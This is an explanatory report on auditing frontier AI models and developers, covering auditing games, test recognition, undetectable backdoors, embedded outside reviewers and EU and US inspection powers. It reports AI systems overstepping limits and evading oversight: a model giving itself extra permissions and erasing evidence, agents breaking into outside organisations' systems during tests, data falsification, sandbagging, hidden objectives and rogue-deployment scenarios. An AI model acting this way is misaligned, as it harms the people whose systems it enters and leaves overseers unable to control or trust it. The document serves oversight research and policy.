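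The helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the last three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could have had the model continue plain text, it never did. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

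Access to internals helped with some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. One of the models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned a particular law. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked out features related to AI governance, but in 15 when it could write the start of the model's answers with help from the second model.

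The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If yearly audits each had an independent 22.2% chance of catching a flaw, detecting it would take about four years on average.

These results don't settle the dispute in O'Neil's favour. Sheshadri and colleagues class the most successful techniques as black-box, but many commercial services don't let customers write the start of the model's answer or turn off the chat format, so an auditor with an ordinary account on one of those services couldn't use them. The agent also had no access to training data. The success rates overstate how well a real auditor would do, because at least some of the ten guesses are usually wrong and a real auditor has no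 list of correct answers to check them against.

An auditing tool that came out two months later does need the weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on. An agent with this tool succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the other white-box tools. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their best tool.

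Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on models from the earlier games. A replica of Anthropic's model with the hidden objective admitted to 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2, but never stated the objective. The two models from the sandbagging game described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for other flawed models that were not sandbagging. Because the sandbagging models gave such answers only about twice as often, an auditor would have to compare rates over many answers.

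Anthropic also uses natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in words. One model describes a set of activations in a sentence or more, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly use these tools before a model's release. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, whereas an auditor who saw only the commands might have taken it for routine clean-up.

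But the descriptions often contain false statements, and running the tool on every word of a long transcript costs too much. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false statements with extra training, but could not make the tool better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Auditors may also receive a retrained copy of the model the tool was made for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied such tools to copies trained to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions named the word at between 14% and 27% of positions in the text.

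Nearly all of these figures come from flaws that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how the flaw was planted, and that nobody knows how well they carry over to behaviour that arises by itself. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their planted bias more often (correlation 0.79). Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, because narrow retraining changes only a small part of the model.

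### When a model recognises a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, did better than its predecessors.

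Small differences between models mean little, because the results also depend on how the researchers phrase the question and which model wrote the real conversations. All the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The scores also measure only how well a model can recognise a test when asked, while in an actual audit it would have to consider that possibility without being prompted.

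Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days.

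A model's written reasoning can also understate how often it considers whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model's activations suggested it privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts. In 6.5% of individual turns, the activations showed this and the text did not, while both showed it in 0.3%. An auditor who read only the text would have missed about 96% of the turns in which the activations gave a clear sign.

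It is less certain whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the relevant activations changed the model's behaviour on safety tests. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models may have recognised other tests without writing that down.

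Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the tests exaggerate the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

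### Planted behaviour that no test can detect

A dishonest developer or employee can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that auditors cannot detect some backdoors if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their result for black-box access applies to any model. If secure digital signatures exist, someone can make a backdoored version of a model that auditors cannot distinguish from the original by sending inputs. Even if the auditors can query both versions, no realistic amount of computing will let them find an input on which the two differ, unless they know the secret key. The proof leaves open whether auditors could find the backdoor by studying the weights.

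Their result for white-box access is more alarming but much narrower. They proved that an auditor with all the weights and all the training data still cannot tell whether certain simple kinds of model contain a backdoor. In these models, training adjusts only part of the network and leaves the rest at random values. The proof rests on stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. It does not cover large language models, so it does not show that a backdoor in one of them would be equally well hidden.

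Both proofs cover only flaws that are planted deliberately, and they don't imply that every planted behaviour is undetectable, since auditors found many in the games. An auditor may also be able to remove a behaviour without detecting it, as with sandbagging, although Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be made to survive the usual kinds of further training. The proofs cover only what an auditor can learn from the model and its training data, so the company's other records and its staff may still reveal a backdoor.

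## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

Reading a company's records and questioning its staff may reveal a flaw that no test of its model would show, but outsiders usually need the company's permission to do either. In 2026 several frontier developers gave that permission to small groups of reviewers. Apart from audits that the law requires, such reviews are voluntary, and the company and the reviewers negotiate what the reviewers may see and publish. These voluntary reviews are inspections by agreement, and they are also audits if the reviewers apply stated criteria.

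*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Reviewers therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgement, and readers who want to check that judgement need to see the evidence behind it.

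Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: a model may sabotage the training of its successor long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and models can recognise tests. Apollo adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 arose earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two reasons hold regardless of who does the reviewing.

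### From contract to publication

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published the terms of a six-week review at OpenAI that was due to begin in early December 2026. The reviewers will study the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting a fault in the scoring). They will judge how well those tests capture such behaviour, not whether the models are safe.

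OpenAI has to approve each reviewer and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The reviewers work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe enough. They may run some of their own tests. They can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

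Reviewers can also talk to employees, but they may not be free to publish what they hear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was off for a month, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, provided it has access to them. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

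Before publication, OpenAI reads Transluce's report and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can say whether the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report.

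Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds something alarming in one of them, the committee will learn of it but the public will not. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but for other flaws it means that regulators and customers find out later.

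### METR's review of four companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, carried out a broader review in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

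Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR tested the models and combined the results with public research and the findings of a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which an outsider had tried to defeat the company's safeguards. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

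METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards (opportunity). It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Its assessment period ended on 16 March and the public report came out about nine weeks later, when the situation was already changing.

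The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. But they could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that it did not mention the removal of some interesting supporting details.

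A company could also leave without anyone outside knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left after seeing METR's findings. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

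### METR at Anthropic

A longer review followed at a single company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team there from 12 August until 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. The team wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If the speed-up is large, dangerous abilities may arrive before the company or anyone else has prepared for them. Outsiders cannot see how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving.

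The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered both released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines measures of a model's abilities into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR guessed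 that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say whether its findings depended on it. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR on the central question.

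The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private report's figures to calculate the speed-up on one of the company's main indicators and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

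The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the company's doubt about which side of the line it was on, and nobody could have known that without the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered.

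METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. An outsider could not have made most of these criticisms without seeing the survey.

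### What reviewers take on trust

Reviewers who read a company's records still have to assume that the records are genuine and that the company has not hidden others. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much they depend on such assumptions.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
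| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company tells them, though they cannot rule out serious deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2, but they still cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
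| AAL-4 | The same range, with checks against deception | Nothing that would let the company deceive them about something important | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want researchers to develop the methods needed for the two highest levels, and companies to try them early. METR's work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some ways, since the team studied the whole company's research and compared its public statements with private data. But Anthropic supplied that data, and nothing in the published account suggests that METR would have found a second set of figures if Anthropic had kept one.

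Falsifying records to deceive reviewers would be risky, because many employees would have to keep quiet and any of them could go to a journalist. Choosing what to show reviewers is easier and doesn't require lying. A company can agree to a review of only its safest model, or of the one procedure that works well. Limits on reviewers' scope and independence are therefore likely to become a problem before forged records do.

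### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this can matter. Large polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system for two years in about half of 473 factories, picked at random. These factories did not choose their auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. A second team remeasured some of the same chimneys and drains to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

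Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

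The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. The checking may be the hardest part to copy in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings. A second team could also repeat one of METR's tests of a model, but it could not use a measurement to check a judgement that a rogue deployment is "plausible". Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, but it would need the standards that Cotra says are missing.

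The best-known AI reviewers have avoided the most direct conflict of interest, which is being paid by the company they review. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, as well as standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

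But the company still chooses who comes in, and a reviewer who offends it may not get access again. METR acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to let them leave silently and how hard it resisted removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers and regulators might have found them useful. METR stands by its conclusions, and its later criticism of Anthropic shows that it will contradict a company that gives it access. Still, like the Gujarat auditors, METR needs the goodwill of the companies it reviews, although the auditors' readings were far less reliable than anything known about METR's work.

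Some arrangements are closer to consulting. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, is also working inside OpenAI, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. OpenAI may well fix more flaws with Goodfire's help, but outsiders have less reason to treat such work as an independent check.

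Reviewers can refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in which Apollo declined to give any formal judgement. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, a refusal doesn't oblige the company to delay a release.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce had already written that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

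Apollo planned to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, listed four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages:

- Training did not reward subversion.
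- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records, and let Apollo talk to researchers.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed at what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

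Chen was writing about the initial access and Meinke about the whole assessment, so both could have described the same offer if OpenAI meant to begin with one part of one model's training and widen the access later. But if Meinke is right about the full scope, Apollo could assess at most the first of the four claims, and only for one model. Evidence that one stage of training did not reward subversion would not show whether a model had attempted subversion while working inside the company. Treating it as if it did would be an abstraction error, as Brundage and colleagues describe it.

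Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing that the access offered was less than OpenAI's announcement had promised and not enough to assess Apollo's four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already described the terms as falling short of what it thinks a credible review of this kind requires. Apollo had therefore accepted a compromise before the dispute began and left important details for later negotiation. OpenAI could then settle those details after the announcement was public and Apollo had committed its staff.

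Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A public dispute about scope is awkward for both sides, but readers learn more from it than they would have from the silent exit in METR's pilot.

### Why companies limit access

Anthropic says it does not publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Its solution is to let reviewers read the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. The evidence it removed from METR's assessment might have helped competitors build stronger models faster. Someone who thinks AI development is already too fast could see that as a safety reason for removing it, but it is also a commercial reason. Readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which mattered more.

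Giving reviewers access also creates security risks, because a thief who cannot break into an AI company may try its reviewers instead. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. It called both attacks near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

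Reviewers also need to keep some information secret, because a company that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues that both evaluators and model owners need protection, and explores cryptography and special hardware that might provide it. Brundage and colleagues suggest simpler measures, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for them.

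These concerns explain why companies remove details from public reports and make reviewers work on site, but they are weaker reasons to limit what reviewers can examine. Once OpenAI has screened six people and put them in a secure room, letting them read the records of a second model adds some risk of a leak, but probably much less than admitting them did. Reviews also take staff time, and METR thanked employees at all four companies for the substantial effort they had put into its pilot. A company may also not want outsiders to find something that would delay a release.

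### The agreement to hire auditors

In September 2026, several American companies signed a White House accord on AI that included a promise to work with external auditors or evaluators but set no dates. In early December, six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the terms. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

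The commitments are voluntary, and none sets a date by which an auditor must finish. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. How much the auditor could then find would depend on the contract's terms, including what the auditor may see and publish and who can end the work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has already presented its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts that, a company could satisfy the accord with a review as narrow as the one Meinke described.

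## What regulators may inspect and what inspection achieves

Apollo could not make OpenAI widen its review, but a regulator with the right legal powers can demand the records of a second model and fine the company if it refuses. A company also cannot withdraw from an official investigation because it dislikes the draft report, as the companies in METR's pilot could.

Officials can also choose what to ask about. OpenAI's reviewers study the subjects they negotiated with OpenAI, whereas an official who hears that an agent deleted its own logs can ask about that. If companies can be penalized for misleading answers, they have more reason to check what they send. Some inspectors can arrive without warning, which matters most for things a company can change quickly. With a week's notice, staff could turn a neglected monitoring program back on, though they probably couldn't retrain a large model.

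European Union law gives officials many of these powers over frontier developers, but not all of them.

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Companies with the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and has had the power to investigate and fine these companies since 2 August 2026.

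Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's published text of the Act, the Commission can begin by requesting the records that the Act requires a company to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

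If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking a rule. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can prompt this kind of evaluation.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what an evaluator may ask for, including the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while using it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, which is roughly what Altman promised OpenAI's reviewers. Retraining, which gave the auditors in the sandbagging game their best evidence, is not on the list. But the list is not exhaustive, and an evaluator with full access to the weights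 could retrain the model if the Commission supplied the computing power.

The company knows that an evaluation is coming, since the Commission has to set a time limit for providing access. But it may not find out what the evaluators try, because the Commission can order it to switch off any logging that would record their work, which keeps the test questions secret.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the company or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This should help prevent the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat. The requirement could also count against Apollo, METR and Transluce, which have agreements with developers and are among the few groups that have done such work.

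*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that intentionally or negligently refuses access or sends misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company that expected to earn billions from a new model might still prefer a fine to a long delay.

The Commission can also act against the model itself. Article 93 allows it to require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases where there appears to be a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These measures work best against a flaw in a single product. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a company could claim to have fixed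 the problem or replaced the model with another. He thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggests that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problems.

### Entering the building

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no right to enter a developer's offices or search its files. The Commission does have that right over very large online platforms and search engines under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Under the relevant article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, officials may enter the premises, copy records, seal rooms, and question any member of staff about the subject of the inspection. They can also require the company to explain its algorithms and organisation.

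The Commission must tell the national regulator about the inspection in good time, but the article does not require similar notice to the company. If the company resists, the member state must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the order is genuine and that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is needed.

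| | OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act, very large platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The company and the reviewers | The Commission | The Commission |
| Documents | Those the company agrees to show | Any that are needed to judge compliance | Any records related to the service, with copies |
| Offices | By invitation | No right of entry in Articles 91 to 93 | Officials may enter and seal them |
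| Staff | By agreement | No right to question individuals in Articles 91 to 93 | Officials may question them and record the answers |
| If the company refuses | The reviewers can publish the refusal | A fine | Penalties, and help from the police |

The difference matters for finding flaws in the company rather than the model. If managers overruled the safety team before a release and nobody wrote it down, an evaluator with the weights would never learn of it, but an inspector who could question the safety team without having to go through the company's lawyers might. The Commission's powers over models also do little to solve the problem that limits Brundage and colleagues' lower assurance levels, because the Commission still has to trust companies to send everything it asks for. The fine for an incomplete answer deters a company only if the company thinks the Commission might discover what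 is missing.

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act narrowed this gap, at least for some products. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can now conduct on-site inspections. But this power appears to cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not the general-purpose models inside them. Many questions about frontier developers concern models that are not yet in any product.

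### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of the Commission's powers concerns two incidents in the summer of 2026. During tests, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. The Commission wanted more details of the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

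On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had also got into three companies' systems during a test, but the reported plans do not mention Google.

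The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the two relevant exemptions. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

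Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a product goes on the market. A laboratory accident falls outside the Act on that reading, however serious it is. The Commission, however, told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

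The exception for real-world testing seems to help the Commission, because the agents reached real companies' computers. But the developers had not meant to test them there, so it is unclear whether the escape counts as a test in real-world conditions. It may also be harder to argue that the model was still in testing if a company had already released a version of it or used it in its own business. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

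If the companies' argument succeeds, the exemption will leave the Commission weakest before a model's release, when its powers are most needed. In that period a warning about irreversible harm may still come in time, and a model that does its damage during a test may never reach the market. Under its own reading, the Commission could ask how a developer contains a model while the developer is still training it.

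### What American officials can check

American states have relied more on making companies publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, and it gives public bodies ways to verify their claims.

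The report treats SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, at a time when officials might do harm by acting too early or too late. It also acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Until then, officials will have to trust what companies tell them more than they can verify it. They can compare a company's framework with the incidents it reports, but both come from the company. A public framework makes false statements riskier, because an employee who knows that the company isn't following it can point to the promise it has broken.

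New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

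A company will therefore be unable to avoid an Illinois audit, whereas it could avoid METR's pilot. But compulsory audits can still be poor. Gujarat also required audits by law, yet the factories chose and paid their auditors, who failed to report most violations. The quality of the Illinois audits will depend largely on who picks the auditors and whether anyone checks their work. The audits will also be a year apart, so a flaw that arises between them could go unnoticed for months.

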